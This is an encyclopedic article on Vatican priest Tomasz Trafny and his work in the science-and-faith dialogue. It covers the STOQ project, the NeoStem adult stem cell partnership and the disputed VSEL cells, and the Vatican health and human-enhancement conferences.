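# Tomasz Trafny and the Vatican's science and faith department

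## His training, his posts and the offices he worked for

Tomasz Trafny (born 1970) is a Polish Catholic priest who joined the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture in 2006 and headed its Science and Faith department, which handled dialogue with scientists. The Council was part of the Roman Curia, the central offices through which the pope governs the Catholic Church, and until 2022 it was responsible for the Church's relations with culture, the arts and science. Trafny's work there included a teaching and research programme at the Church's universities in Rome, a partnership with the American stem cell company NeoStem, a series of Vatican health conferences from 2016 on, and the Holy See's pavilion at Expo 2020 Dubai.

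Most of the facts about his life come from short speaker biographies, usually written for conferences that the Council co-hosted. They are reliable enough for posts and dates, but they are promotional and give little idea of what he did in each post.

### From Darłowo to Rome

Trafny comes from Darłowo, a town on Poland's Baltic coast, and studied philosophy and theology at the Catholic University of Lublin, according to the World Science Forum's *Msgr. Tomasz Trafny*, a speaker page from 2017. He became a priest of the Archdiocese of Lublin in 1996. The Adult Stem Cell Conference's *Reverend Tomasz Trafny*, a biography from 2011, lists his first assignments as assistant in the parish of Kazimierz Dolny and chaplain at a hospice and at the Medical University of Lublin. He then did postgraduate work in philosophy, first in Lublin and then at the Pontifical Lateran University, a papal university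 in Rome.

None of the biographies names a degree or thesis, gives him the title of doctor, or mentions any training in a natural science. Before 2006 his contact with medicine seems to have been pastoral, through the hospice and the medical university. This may help to explain why so much of his later work concerned patients and treatments, but that is a guess, since the biographies don't make the link.

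In 2006 he moved to the Council as head of the Science and Faith department. He appears as "Reverend" or "Father" in the biographies of 2011 and 2012, and by 2017 he was "Monsignor", an honorary title the pope grants to some priests.

### The STOQ Project

When Trafny arrived, the department's main project was already three years old. It was called STOQ, short for Science, Theology and the Ontological Quest; ontology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists and in what sense. Cardinal Paul Poupard, then the Council's president, explained the project to journalists in March 2005, and the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione della seconda fase del Progetto STOQ* (2005) contains the full speeches.

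Poupard traced STOQ to the commission on the Galileo case, which Pope John Paul II set up in 1981 and Poupard led until it finished in 1992. The pope had not ruled out the Church falling into a similar conflict again. Poupard concluded from the commission's work that each discipline has to know its own methods and limits, and that positions that look opposed can often fit within a wider view. STOQ was meant to apply these lessons by having scientists, philosophers and theologians teach in the same faculties. He also said that scientists needed to drop the prejudice that religion was a leftover from a mythical past, and believers the prejudice that science was an attempt to reduce human beings to matter.

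The Lateran University, the Gregorian University and the Regina Apostolorum Athenaeum, all in Rome, ran the programme, and the Council coordinated them. Money came from the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on the borders of science and religion, and from smaller sponsors in Italy and elsewhere. Poupard gave no figures, but he said Templeton's support had allowed the universities to invite well-known teachers, including the Nobel laureate Werner Arber, the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose and the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg.

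The project's first task was teaching, and its aim, as given in English in Catholic News Agency's *Vatican unveils project bringing together Science and Theology*, was to form "specialists in the field of dialogue between science and faith". Students of philosophy and theology could take graduate courses towards a degree and transfer credits between universities. Gianfranco Basti, the project's director in 2005, said the organisers had also added courses in mathematics and the natural sciences, so that students would learn some science as well as the philosophy of it. The pontifical universities had once taught these subjects but had stopped during the previous century.

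Each institution also had a research theme. The Gregorian worked on the foundations of the philosophy of science and nature, the Lateran on formal ways of stating the relation between the sciences and the humanities, and Regina Apostolorum on biology and bioethics. Basti promised six books by the end of 2006, two from each institution, in a collection that the Council would edit. Trafny's biographies list him as director of the "STOQ Project Research Series", which is presumably the same collection under a slightly different name.

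For the first year Basti reported 12 courses and 4 seminars with just over 300 students, six doctoral grants, and some 1,200 people at 32 public conferences and two workshops. Events drew 38 people on average and 75 at most. Those are modest figures for what the Holy See Press Office introduced as one of the most prestigious research programmes of its kind in the world. Basti based his case for the project on who studied at Rome's pontifical universities, rather than on audience size. Most of the Church's bishops and cardinals, and practically all popes of recent centuries, had studied there, so a seminar of a few dozen students might well include people who would later run dioceses. Attendance figures from 2005 can't show whether STOQ's graduates did carry the dialogue into such posts.

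The organisers had planned the programme for three academic years, 2003 to 2006. In the second year, Faith's *Cutting Edge. A Monthly Review Of Scientific News* noted that three more universities had made links with it. Trafny became executive director in the year the original plan ended and held the post until 2012. The design, the universities and the original funder were all in place before he came, and credit for them belongs to Poupard, Basti and their colleagues.

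The Council's presidency changed early in that term, and by September 2008 the president was Gianfranco Ravasi, an archbishop and later a cardinal. He remained Trafny's superior until at least 2021. In September 2008, Ravasi and three professors presented a large STOQ event to the press, a five-day conference on evolution planned for March 2009, 150 years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza stampa di presentazione del convegno internazionale "Biological Evolution"* (2008) names the Gregorian and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana as the organisers and the Council as patron.

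Liaugminas (2009) described the meeting for a Chicago Catholic newspaper in *Evolving dialogue between religion and science*. Cardinal William Levada, head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, opened it by saying that the Church has room for both evolution and a creator, and declined to take a side on properly scientific questions. Biologists, physicists, philosophers and theologians then spent the week discussing Darwin's theory. Liaugminas names Gennaro Auletta, a philosopher at the Gregorian, as one of the organisers and does not mention Trafny. An executive director of STOQ presumably had some part in a STOQ conference of this size, but it is unclear what part.

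### From project to foundation

In January 2012 Pope Benedict XVI turned the project into a permanent body, the Science and Faith – STOQ Foundation, based at the Holy See. The founding document is dated 10 January in the *Indice generale* of an Italian collection of Church texts, and the Holy See's official gazette, Acta Apostolicae Sedis (2012), printed the statute. Catholic News Agency (2012) reported that the foundation had legal personality in both Church and civil law, so it could act in its own name, whereas the project had depended on the Council and the universities. Ravasi was to lead the foundation.

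Trafny, whom the agency called executive director, spoke for the new body. He said its task was to offer people a coherent picture of society, culture and the human being in which they could find a place for both religion and science. He doubted that most people saw the two as opposed, but he saw confusion about where each belonged in a person's life. This is a milder view of the problem than Poupard's seven years earlier. It also suggests a different job, since Poupard wanted to overcome mutual prejudice between scholars, whereas Trafny was talking about the general public.

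He also set out an ambition for the foundation, saying it would be "a reference point for all dialogue involving science and faith". But the Vatican had other channels to scientists, including its own astronomical observatory. John Paul II had written the observatory's director a long letter on science and religion in 1988.

Trafny was secretary of the foundation's scientific committee from 2013 and general secretary of its board of trustees from 2014, according to the World Science Forum page. By 2021 the foundation's president was Renato Poletti, a former senior official in Italy's transport ministry with a degree in forestry and environmental sciences. Trafny answered to Ravasi in the Council. Ravasi also appointed Poletti, according to Vatican Conference 2021's *Renato Poletti*.

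A third name, STOQ International, causes some confusion. In 2011, before the foundation existed, the Adult Stem Cell Conference biography called Trafny the chairman of STOQ International and listed a separate website for it. Vatican Conference 2018's *Msgr. Tomasz Trafny* (2018) puts the chairmanship in the past tense and the foundation post in the present. STOQ International was most likely an earlier organisation, or an earlier label for the project's work abroad, which the foundation absorbed or replaced. Neither biography gives its legal form or the date it ended, so it is safer not to assume that it and the foundation were the same body.

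From 2014 to 2016 Trafny also sat on an advisory board of the John Templeton Foundation. The foundation had been STOQ's principal named backer in its first years, before Trafny became the project's director. The biographies do not say what the board advised on, or whether the foundation was still supporting STOQ while he sat on it.

### His interests and writings

Trafny's stated interests are mostly philosophical: the philosophy of science and of religion, epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and what biology, regenerative medicine and brain science imply for the idea of a human being. They also include the environment and climate change. Vatican Conference 2021's *Monsignor Tomasz Trafny* credits him with more than 30 papers, three books that he co-wrote and edited, and appearances at more than 200 international conferences and meetings. It doesn't name the papers, and the totals are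 the conference organisers' own. The stem cell partnership led to one of the books, *The Healing Cell* (2013), which he wrote with Robin Smith and Max Gomez.

In *Following the Path of Dialogue Between Science and Faith for Humanity*, a short essay for a health charity's newsletter, Trafny (2021) argues that the COVID-19 pandemic showed institutions fail when they work in isolation. He proposes "collaborative governance", in which public and private bodies work together to do what none could do alone. He writes that religious leaders and scientists were already doing some of this. Congregations had adopted safety rules that scientists and governments devised, and health workers had shown a compassion that is central to many religions. Misinformation was also spreading online, and he wanted discussions between religious leaders and scientists to clarify matters instead of adding to the confusion.

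Trafny then asks what a human being is. In his view, people should study the body, including how it ages, falls ill and regenerates, and combine this with what they know of culture, cuisine, music and religion. Combining the two would give a better definition of being human, and he compares this to what earlier ages called the search for the soul. Gene editing, artificial intelligence and other means of human enhancement (raising human abilities above the normal level) may force people to decide how far to change their own bodies and minds. He thinks a society that understands what it is to be human will be better prepared to decide.

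This last step is the weak point, because two people can agree on every fact about human biology and culture and still disagree on whether to edit an embryo's genes. The essay offers no principle for settling such a dispute and proposes no limit on any of the technologies it names. Its treatment of the soul is also unusual for a Vatican official. Trafny presents the soul as an embodiment of reason, choice, empathy and uniqueness, terms that a reader without any faith could accept. Church teaching goes further. Pius XII wrote in his 1950 encyclical *Humani Generis*, which Liaugminas quotes, that God creates each soul immediately. Leaving this out doesn't mean Trafny denied it, and the newsletter's readers were not a congregation. But the choice fits his job, which was to keep scientists of any belief in the conversation.

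A shorter text on health and the environment, which appears above his name in the *Cura LifeLines Newsletter 2021*, is more openly religious. In it he ties care for nature to care for oneself, other people and one's relationship with God. He cites the Church's teaching that believers are custodians of creation, and from this derives a duty to every living being as well as to humanity.

### The 2022 merger and after

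On 19 March 2022 Pope Francis published *Praedicate Evangelium*, a new constitution for the Roman Curia, which came into force on 5 June. It merged the Council with the Congregation for Catholic Education, the office for Catholic schools and universities, to form the Dicastery for Culture and Education (a dicastery is a department of the Curia). On 26 September the pope named a Portuguese cardinal, José Tolentino de Mendonça, as its prefect, or head. Tolentino de Mendonça had until then run the Vatican's library and archives, according to ACI Africa's *Pope Francis Names New Head of Vatican Dicastery for Culture and Education*.

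The Council's responsibilities passed to the new dicastery's Section for Culture. The section's remit, set out in the Vatican's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, still covers relations with people in the sciences and technology, alongside the arts and sport. The document does not mention the Science and Faith department, but it describes only the two sections and not the units within them, so the department may have kept its name, been renamed or closed.

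Trafny's position after the merger is uncertain. The latest documents that name his post are the conference biography and the newsletter essay of 2021, both of which call him head of the department and general secretary of the foundation. GCatholic's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, last updated on 29 April 2026, does not include him among the senior officials, but this is weak evidence that he left, because the list goes no lower than the two bureau chiefs. One of them, Lech Piechota, has held the culture post since May 2020, when Trafny was still running his department, so Trafny's job probably ranked too low for such a list even then. He may have stayed on in the dicastery, moved to another Church post or gone back to Lublin.

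## The stem cell partnership with NeoStem

In May 2010, four years after Trafny joined the Council, it agreed to work with NeoStem, a publicly traded New York company developing treatments from adult stem cells. Over the next three years the partners held two conferences at the Vatican and produced a book. The partnership also linked the Council to a type of cell that several laboratories could not find.

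### Why the Church supported adult stem cells

Stem cells can renew themselves and develop into more specialised cells, so doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos of 100 to 200 cells, created by in vitro fertilisation, and can form any kind of cell in the body. Adult stem cells come from the tissues of a person already born, such as bone marrow, and normally form a narrower range of cells. Doctors have used them for decades in marrow transplants to treat leukaemia and other blood diseases.

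The Church teaches that human life begins at conception, and taking stem cells from an embryo destroys it. Many scientists reply that these embryos would never have become babies, and that using them to save lives is better than throwing them away. In *The Vatican's New Clothes*, a critical essay on the NeoStem partnership, Neumann recalls that John Paul II condemned experiments even on embryos already due for destruction, as a crime against their dignity as human beings.

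The Church has no such objection to adult cells. It also accepts cells from the placenta and the umbilical cord, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Teams With U.S. Company to Advance Ethical Stem-Cell Research*. It had a practical reason to promote this work, because its opposition to embryonic research exposed it to the charge of denying sick people a cure. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Neumann quotes, called the Church's position "a horrible bind". If adult cells worked as well as embryonic ones, patients could be treated without destroying embryos.

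Support for adult stem cell research was Church policy before Trafny took it up. Benedict XVI had urged Catholic scientific institutions to do more of it in 2006. In April 2010 the Vatican backed a project on intestinal stem cells that the University of Maryland led and a Vatican-owned hospital had joined. The partnership with NeoStem a month later differed in that NeoStem was a commercial company.

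### The agreement of May 2010

Trafny and Robin Smith, a physician who was NeoStem's chairman and chief executive, announced the agreement at a news conference in New York. Trafny told Gallagher, in *Vatican and biopharma company collaborate*, that they had met because the two organisations had offices in the same building there. He also said the agreement was confidential, so outsiders know only the terms the partners chose to disclose.

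NeoStem worked through its charity, the Stem for Life Foundation, and the Council worked through its own, STOQ International. Their joint press release (NeoStem 2011) describes STOQ International as a tax-exempt non-profit operating in the United States, so it was probably separate from the later STOQ foundation.

The partners planned publications, educational programmes and university courses for faculties of theology and philosophy, as well as a three-day conference at the Vatican in November 2011. Smith also wanted bioethics courses in high schools. According to Global Sisters Report, Trafny wanted to give pastors and bishops enough science to answer Catholics' questions. He said the Church should be able to tell people it had done the research, instead of only expecting them to obey.

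### The million dollars

NeoStem reported in *Breakthrough* (2010), its press release on the agreement, that the Council, through STOQ International, was making "an economic commitment of one million dollars" to start the collaboration. Vatican Radio's *Breakthrough* (2010) covered the announcement in much the same words but did not mention the money. When reporters in New York asked where the money came from, Trafny answered that "lots of donors" had offered support because they worried about the education of children. He named none of them, and remarked that Americans always asked about money and Europeans never would.

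Later accounts described the commitment differently. HealthWorks Collective carried a report that the Vatican had decided to invest the $1 million in NeoStem. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican, N.Y. Firm Connect on Bioethics* said the Vatican was contributing it "toward NeoStem's efforts", and Scientific American's *Has Mariusz Ratajczak Found the Holy Grail of Stem Cells?* said the Vatican was donating it, through a foundation, for the company's research on one type of cell. Winfield's (2011) Associated Press story, *Vatican, biotech firm host adult stem cell meeting*, described a five-year, $1 million Vatican initiative of which the partnership was only a part. Smith denied that the Vatican was investing in her company or owned shares in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican signs deal to collaborate on adult stem cell research*.

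The word "investment" is almost certainly wrong, because it implies shares or some other claim on the company, and none of these reports identifies one. "Commitment" has the best support, but a commitment is a promise, and no public record here shows how much STOQ International paid, when, or to whom. The idea that the million went to laboratory research also fits badly with Trafny's statement in the 2010 release that the collaboration "could lead to" significant funding for NeoStem's cells, which referred to later money. In June 2011 the partners were still asking the public for donations through the Stem for Life website. At most, the record shows that STOQ International promised a million dollars of donors' money to a joint programme that was largely educational. Some of it may have reached NeoStem's scientists, but there is no evidence either way.

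### Trafny's reasons, and the objection to a listed partner

Trafny told the Los Angeles Times that the Vatican chose NeoStem because the company shared the Church's moral position and wanted to study the cultural impact of its own work, whereas many companies looked only at profit. He called the arrangement unusual and said the Vatican had never entered into such a collaboration before. Although a contract between a Vatican office and a company was new, the Church had funded stem cell research before. Nicanor Austriaco, a Dominican priest and molecular biologist, told the National Catholic Register that the Archdiocese of Sydney and several Korean dioceses had already paid for some.

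Trafny said the Council had investigated NeoStem first, mainly to find out whether the two had the same objective. He described a check of the company's ethics but did not mention any outside review of its science. Even on ethics, the match was looser than he suggested. Smith spoke of preserving life, but NeoStem's main reason for avoiding embryonic cells was safety, so it could change course if those cells became safer. Trafny wasn't worried. He said adult cells were the safest and most promising option, so NeoStem had no reason to spend money on anything else. That argument was commercial and would hold only while the market favored adult cells.

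The more serious objection was that a Vatican office had lent its name to a company with shares to sell. Smith openly compared the agreement to the Good Housekeeping seal, which an American magazine gives to products it approves, and said "This is the Vatican seal of approval." Gallagher asked both partners whether NeoStem qualified as a socially responsible investment for Catholics. Smith said yes, and Trafny agreed, saying they shared the same values on adult stem cells. An official of the Roman Curia was thus endorsing a stock to Catholic readers. By the autumn of 2011, NeoStem's stock had fallen about 70% from its high of the previous year. "Who buys into a company when the stock prices are falling?" asked Alan Trounson, president of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which funds stem cell research.

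Smith blamed the weak economy for the price and replied that the Vatican held no shares. Vatican officials conceded to the Associated Press that the partnership was unusual, and Trafny answered that NeoStem's research and mission matched the Vatican's concerns. These replies address whether the Vatican stood to gain or lose money, but not whether its name helped NeoStem attract investors, the benefit Smith had described. Trafny also said that the collaboration was open to other firms and institutions. A wider group would have made it look less like an endorsement of one company, but the organisers' later list of results includes no second company.

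### The conferences and the book

The first conference, "Adult Stem Cells: Science and the Future of Man and Culture", ran from 9 to 11 November 2011, with 350 invited guests. The Vatican's offices for health care and for bioethics supported it. The programme included scientists, public figures and patients. Speakers included Tommy Thompson, a former US health secretary, the Jesuit bioethicist Kevin FitzGerald, and David Prentice of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group. Sharon Porter, a patient with systemic scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin and internal organs, told reporters that stem cell treatment had changed her life. She said doctors had removed her stem cells, destroyed her immune system and put the cells back to rebuild it.

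In June, Trafny had promised that supporters of embryonic research would also have a chance to "explain the reasoning behind their position", according to Vatican Radio's *Vatican, US firm to host congress to promote adult stem-cell therapy* (2011). It is hard to tell how far he kept this promise. At least one invited speaker, Caplan, rejects the Church's premise. He told Neumann in 2013 that embryos are at most potential people. But the press wrote mostly about the days before the meeting and its opening, and there seems to be no report of anyone defending embryonic research from the platform.

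The partners held a second conference from 11 to 13 April 2013. Stem for Life Foundation's *Initiative Accomplishments* (2012), a web page that the organisers later updated, reports hundreds of participants at each conference. It also lists a special issue of the Council's journal, *Cultures and Faith*, with articles by speakers from 2011. An online course on adult stem cells was still in preparation, and the page mentions none of the university courses announced in 2010, so by this measure the partners had more success holding events than changing what Catholic faculties taught.

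The book came out in the same month as the second conference. Trafny wrote it with Smith and Max Gomez, a television medical correspondent and trustee of the Stem for Life Foundation. The three had presented the first copy to Benedict XVI in June 2012, when its title was *Our Stem Cells: The Mystery of Life and Secrets of Healing*. It appeared as *The Healing Cell: How the Greatest Revolution in Medical History Is Changing Your Life* and included an address by the pope. Trafny hoped it would show readers they did not have to choose between faith and science.

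Vatican Radio announced a survey of breakthroughs in which adult stem cells repaired hearts, cured diabetes and halted Alzheimer's disease. These claims went well beyond established medicine. Winfield had reported seven months earlier that transplants were standard for blood diseases, while adult cell treatments for heart attacks, diabetes and multiple sclerosis were still under study. The lead author ran a company that hoped to sell such treatments, so readers had good reason to be cautious, regardless of the pope's contribution.

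### The dispute over VSELs

The 2010 press release focused on very small embryonic-like stem cells, or VSELs. Mariusz Ratajczak, a Polish biologist at the University of Louisville, and his colleagues first described them in 2006, in the bone marrow of mice. The cells were smaller than red blood cells, and the group reported that they were pluripotent, meaning able to form every type of tissue. NeoStem acquired exclusive rights to them in 2007. If Ratajczak was right, a patient's own marrow could supply cells as versatile as embryonic ones without the destruction of embryos, which the Church opposes. Trafny said in the release that he was "particularly excited" about VSELs.

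In April 2012, a team in Leipzig published the first failed replication, *Very Small Embryonic-Like Stem Cells Purified from Umbilical Cord Blood* (Danova-Alt, Heider and colleagues, 2012). The team isolated the cells from human cord blood and tested them for 22 surface molecules, most of them typical of some kind of stem cell. It found only three, all also found on mature blood cells. The cells did not multiply in any of the culture conditions the team tried, and most had an abnormal number of chromosomes. The team concluded that the cells were defective and inactive, but acknowledged that the mouse cells might be different.

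Szade, Bukowska-Strakova and colleagues (2013), in *Murine Bone Marrow Lin−Sca-1+CD45− Very Small Embryonic-Like (VSEL) Cells*, then examined the mouse cells in Krakow. They tested individual cells for activity of Oct-4, a gene that marks pluripotent cells. They found it in none of 44 VSELs, but in 16 of 42 embryonic stem cells tested the same way. With the DNA probes from the earlier reports, they detected a signal in VSELs, but also in control samples that should have given none. The original evidence for Oct-4 may therefore have been an artefact of the test.

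The study that drew most attention came from Irving Weissman's laboratory at Stanford in July 2013. *Scientists unable to find evidence of 'embryonic-like' cells in marrow* (2013), the university's own account, describes its design and results. The researchers followed the published methods and found that most particles of the right size were debris or dead cells with too little DNA. In case the size had been misjudged, they also tested larger cells with the right surface molecules. These showed no Oct-4, did not form the spheres typical of pluripotent cells, and could not produce blood cells. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge added a theoretical doubt in comments to the Science Media Centre. Pluripotent cells form tumours when they sit outside an early embryo, so such tumours should be common if adults carried these cells all over the body.

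Some researchers did find evidence for VSELs. Diane Krause's team at Yale sent a researcher to Louisville to learn the technique, then isolated the cells and reported that they could form lung tissue in mice. Russell Taichman of the University of Michigan also thought he had found them, but he was not fully independent. Dimond notes that he was a collaborator on NeoStem's $1.2 million federal grant for repairing bone with VSELs.

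Ratajczak, Ratajczak and Kucia (2019), in *Very Small Embryonic-Like Stem Cells (VSELs)*, counted at least 20 independent groups that had confirmed that the cells exist, and argued that the Stanford team had not followed the full sorting protocol. They accepted, however, that nobody had yet shown the cells could rebuild working tissue. Cancedda and Mastrogiacomo (2024), in a sympathetic review, *The Phoenix of stem cells*, report that the University of Louisville investigated allegations about duplicated images in 2021 and found no misconduct. *From Biological Waste to Therapeutic Resources*, a more recent review, called VSELs "promising but still controversial". Negative results can't prove that a rare cell doesn't exist, but nobody has yet demonstrated that VSELs are a likely source of treatments, as NeoStem and the Council had promoted them.

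Trafny's enthusiasm in 2010 is easy to defend. No laboratory had yet published a failure, and US government agencies took the cells seriously enough to give NeoStem and its partner institutions $4.5 million in grants. This defence was weaker by the second conference, in 2013, because the Leipzig paper was a year old and Weissman had presented some of his results in April 2012 at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, inside Vatican City. Weissman told Dimond he was annoyed that Church representatives "act as if they don't know the scientific data". Ratajczak still spoke at the conference, and Caplan wrote that he "enthralled" the clergy.

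Richard Doerflinger of the US bishops' conference told Neumann that VSELs were a small part of a broader field. That is an accurate description of adult stem cell medicine, which does not depend on them, but NeoStem had made them the partnership's selling point. None of the reports on the Stanford study quotes Trafny.

### What became of NeoStem

Smith responded to the Stanford study by comparing the controversy to those over Darwin and Copernicus, and said the company had its own studies under way. Ratajczak was "a little bit scared", according to Business Recorder, because NeoStem wanted to go quickly to the clinic and he thought the cells needed more basic research. The company had planned a human trial for that year, using VSELs to regrow bone lost to gum disease.

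In 2015 NeoStem renamed itself Caladrius Biosciences. It was then promoting a different treatment, a cell therapy for advanced melanoma, whose late-stage trial had a $17.7 million grant from the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. The institute's president had mocked the Vatican's choice of partner four years earlier. Smith resigned as chairman and director that December but stayed on as a consultant, according to Caladrius Biosciences' *Caladrius Announces Changes to Its Board of Directors* (2015). In September 2022 the company merged with another biotechnology firm, Cend, and became Lisata Therapeutics. Smith and Trafny continued to organise health conferences at the Vatican after her time at the company.

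## Meetings on the brain, human enhancement and artificial intelligence

The first two conferences with NeoStem dealt mainly with cells and treatments. The Council's later meetings took up the wider question of how medicine, brain science and computing might change human nature. Trafny co-hosted some of these meetings, but other people made most of the recorded arguments.

### The plenary assembly of 2017

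The Council's members and advisers met in Rome from 15 to 18 November 2017 for a plenary assembly on "The future of humanity: new challenges to anthropology". Anthropology here means an account of what a human being is, not the study of cultures. According to the Jesuit magazine America, 83 people took part. They heard outside experts on medicine and genetics, neuroscience, and artificial intelligence.

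Rafael Vicuña, a Chilean molecular geneticist, described CRISPR, a technique for making precise changes to DNA. He said it might cure previously incurable diseases but might also depersonalise procreation. Kevin FitzGerald, who had spoken at the 2011 stem cell conference, warned against the idea of a perfect human body, because differences between people are part of the health of the species. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted humans to keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. He did not expect a few countries to monopolise AI, because powerful technologies have tended to spread. Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest who had founded a technology think tank, said he was not sure anyone was currently in charge.

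Ravasi explained his worries about all three subjects in *New scenarios*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR. He said that repairing a faulty gene could lead to designing an enhanced type of human. Interventions on neurons could suppress pain in athletes or improve memory, and the idea of moral responsibility would be in danger if people came to see the mind as nothing more than brain function. He also asked whether neural networks might one day escape their inventors' control. He rejected both the view that natural science can explain everything and a theology that confines Christianity to fairy tales. He said each discipline should keep its own methods while learning from the others, which is close to what Poupard had wanted from STOQ. Ravasi added a sense of urgency, telling the magazine *America* that the Church often found itself on the margins of such questions or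 did not intervene.

Francis (2017), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Session*, thanked scientists and admitted that the Church had not always managed to show its appreciation. He then offered three principles. First, the human person is an end and not a means. Second, the benefits of knowledge and technology are for everyone, so society as a whole should decide the direction of research instead of leaving it to the market. Third, not everything technically possible is ethically acceptable. These principles do not settle the hard cases. A gene therapy that restored normal sight and one that gave people better than normal sight could both satisfy the first two principles if everyone had access to them, and the third does not specify where the ethical limit lies.

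None of these three accounts mentions Trafny. The subject fell within his department's remit, so he may well have helped to prepare the assembly, but there is no evidence of what he did. The officials who explained the Council's aims to America were Ravasi and the Council's secretary, Bishop Paul Tighe.

### The health conferences of 2016, 2018 and 2021

The conferences that had begun with NeoStem continued. Joe Biden addressed the third in person in 2016, when he was vice president of the United States, and the fourth by video in 2018, according to a press release that Catholic News World (2021) reposted. By 2018 the Council's co-host was the Cura Foundation, a newer charity that Smith founded.

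The 2018 conference, "Unite to Cure", was invitation-only and had about 300 attendees. The trade magazine GEN called it Smith's brainchild. Researchers, doctors, entrepreneurs and patients spoke about stem cell therapies, gene editing, prevention and investment in health care. Television doctors, including Sanjay Gupta and Mehmet Oz, moderated, and the golfer Jack Nicklaus and the singer Katy Perry were among the presenters.

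Two of its panels went beyond treatment, according to How We Get To Next's *Quality Over Quantity*. Speakers on the gene-editing panel stressed that the planned therapies would alter tissues such as blood, not the reproductive cells that would pass the change on to a patient's children. The other panel discussed how long people should live. Every panellist supported raising average life expectancy to 100 or 120, but only the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wanted to live to 250. The Dominican biologist Nicanor Austriaco objected that there is a life after this one and that quality matters more than quantity. When the panel turned to uploading a mind to a computer, the Mormon elder Dale Renlund said that having a human body is essential to being human.

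The organisers planned to hold the fifth conference at the Vatican in May 2020 but held it online from 6 to 8 May 2021. Its theme, according to the Pontifical Council for Culture's *The Fifth International Conference* (2021), was "Exploring the Mind, Body & Soul", with a subtitle about innovation in health care. The 114 speakers included Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading adviser on COVID-19, and the chief executives of Pfizer and Moderna. The model Cindy Crawford, the conservationist Jane Goodall and, as Winfield (2021) reported, the rock guitarist Joe Perry also took part.

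Trafny told the National Catholic Register (*Vatican Health Conference*) that the Vatican had no budget for the event, so all the money came from outside donors. They included the biotechnology companies Moderna, Celularity, United Therapeutics and Sorrento Therapeutics. The two main grant-makers were the John Templeton Foundation and the Helmsley Charitable Trust, an American health funder. The Helmsley Charitable Trust's grant record *Cura Foundation* (2017) lists $250,000 for the 2018 conference, and its *Cura Foundation* (2019) lists $350,000 for the next one. Grantable's *Cura Foundation*, a page of collected grant data, gives Templeton's contribution as $675,000.

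### Bridging Science and Faith

A Templeton grant supported "Bridging Science and Faith", a series in the 2021 programme. Ravasi, Smith and Trafny hosted the series. Trafny had left Templeton's advisory board about four years before the grant. The series had roundtables on human uniqueness, human enhancement, the agreement between science and faith, and the relationship between mind, body and soul. The Cura Foundation's *Bridging Science and Faith* also lists shorter sessions on the ethics of data and AI, the neuroscience of empathy, and how to define the soul.

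The speakers disagreed about the brain. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor argued, in a passage printed in the *Cura LifeLines Newsletter 2021*, that people's capacities to set goals and make choices cannot be understood as merely the result of neurons interacting without purpose. Julien Musolino of Rutgers University said that a person can be described as an agent with rights, a collection of organs or a collection of particles, and that these descriptions are compatible and suit different purposes. On this view, a full physical account could be correct and still be the wrong one to use in a court or a hospital. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that no theory yet explains a particular experience, such as the taste of chocolate, in terms of brain activity.

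In the session on the soul, Ravasi said that science obviously cannot demonstrate a transcendental reality. This leaves room for faith, but it doesn't help to choose between O'Connor and Musolino, since neither was trying to prove that the soul exists.

### The Human Enhancement Roundtable

Therapy restores normal functioning and enhancement goes beyond it, so distinguishing them requires a standard of what is normal. Carter Snead, a law professor, addressed this problem at the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics. He recommended using natural human functioning as the baseline, according to Notre Dame Law School's *Professor Carter Snead presents at Pontifical Academy for Life assembly*.

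Vaccines are a hard case for this rule because they give healthy people protection they did not have by nature. *A Look At Human Enhancement Technologies* (Gentile, Carr and Birchard, 2018) reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church counts them as enhancements, along with cars and jets. Few people who worry about enhancement have vaccines in mind. So either the baseline has to include resistance to disease, or some enhancements are plainly good and calling a technology an enhancement does not settle whether to allow it.

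Healing is even harder to distinguish from enhancement in the case of ageing. At the 2021 conference, the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair predicted an injection or pill that could repeatedly make the body younger by a decade or more. Nir Barzilai, who studies ageing at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, hoped to get a drug approved to treat "aging" itself. If regulators accepted that, slowing a process that every healthy person goes through would count as healing.

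Trafny was one of the roundtable's four presenters, according to National Catholic Register's *Catholic Perspectives in Short Supply at Vatican Health Conference* (2021). The names of the other three are uncertain. The Cura Foundation lists nearly 40 participants for the whole series by job title, but does not match them to sessions. One entry matches George Church's job titles, but it does not show that he took part in this roundtable. The foundation also lists a welcome by Trafny, without a transcript.

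According to the Register, Trafny raised the ethical problems of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, and urged the scientists not to "destroy who we are" and not to "introduce irreversible changes in our genome". In *Who is influencing whom?*, a critical article in a Catholic magazine, Deardurff adds that the warning came at the end of one presentation, and that the visuals included apparent human clones with barcodes tattooed on their necks.

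The warning about the genome is the most definite limit Trafny is known to have proposed on a technology, and it goes further than his newsletter essay of the same year. But it does not match the distinction between healing and enhancement. Correcting a disease gene in an embryo would be healing, yet the change would pass to later generations and might be impossible to undo. A drug that sharpened a healthy person's memory for an afternoon would be enhancement, but it would wear off. The two phrases are too little to show whether Trafny meant only changes that children inherit, which the 2018 panel had also set aside, or objected to every kind of enhancement.

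Deardurff accepted gene repair for patients and wanted the Vatican to explain why it condemned gene manipulation for other purposes. The request was reasonable, because a warning from a priest will not persuade a scientist who doesn't already share his idea of "who we are". Michael Murray, who ran a charitable foundation and moderated part of the series, addressed the problem more directly. He said that people have to ask what human flourishing looks like before deciding what to enhance, and that scientists aren't equipped to answer that question.

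### Sponsors, celebrities and results

Trafny had told the Register in April 2021 that the meeting was a chance to understand the participants and "challenge them to understand us and our point of view". The format made this difficult. Most contributions were recorded in advance, and journalists could not ask questions. The Register found that the religious segments were much shorter than the medical ones, and that several had no Catholic speaker. Thomas McGovern, a Catholic physician who had attended earlier conferences, told Deardurff that the most useful conversations had always taken place outside the conference rooms, and an online event had no such conversations.

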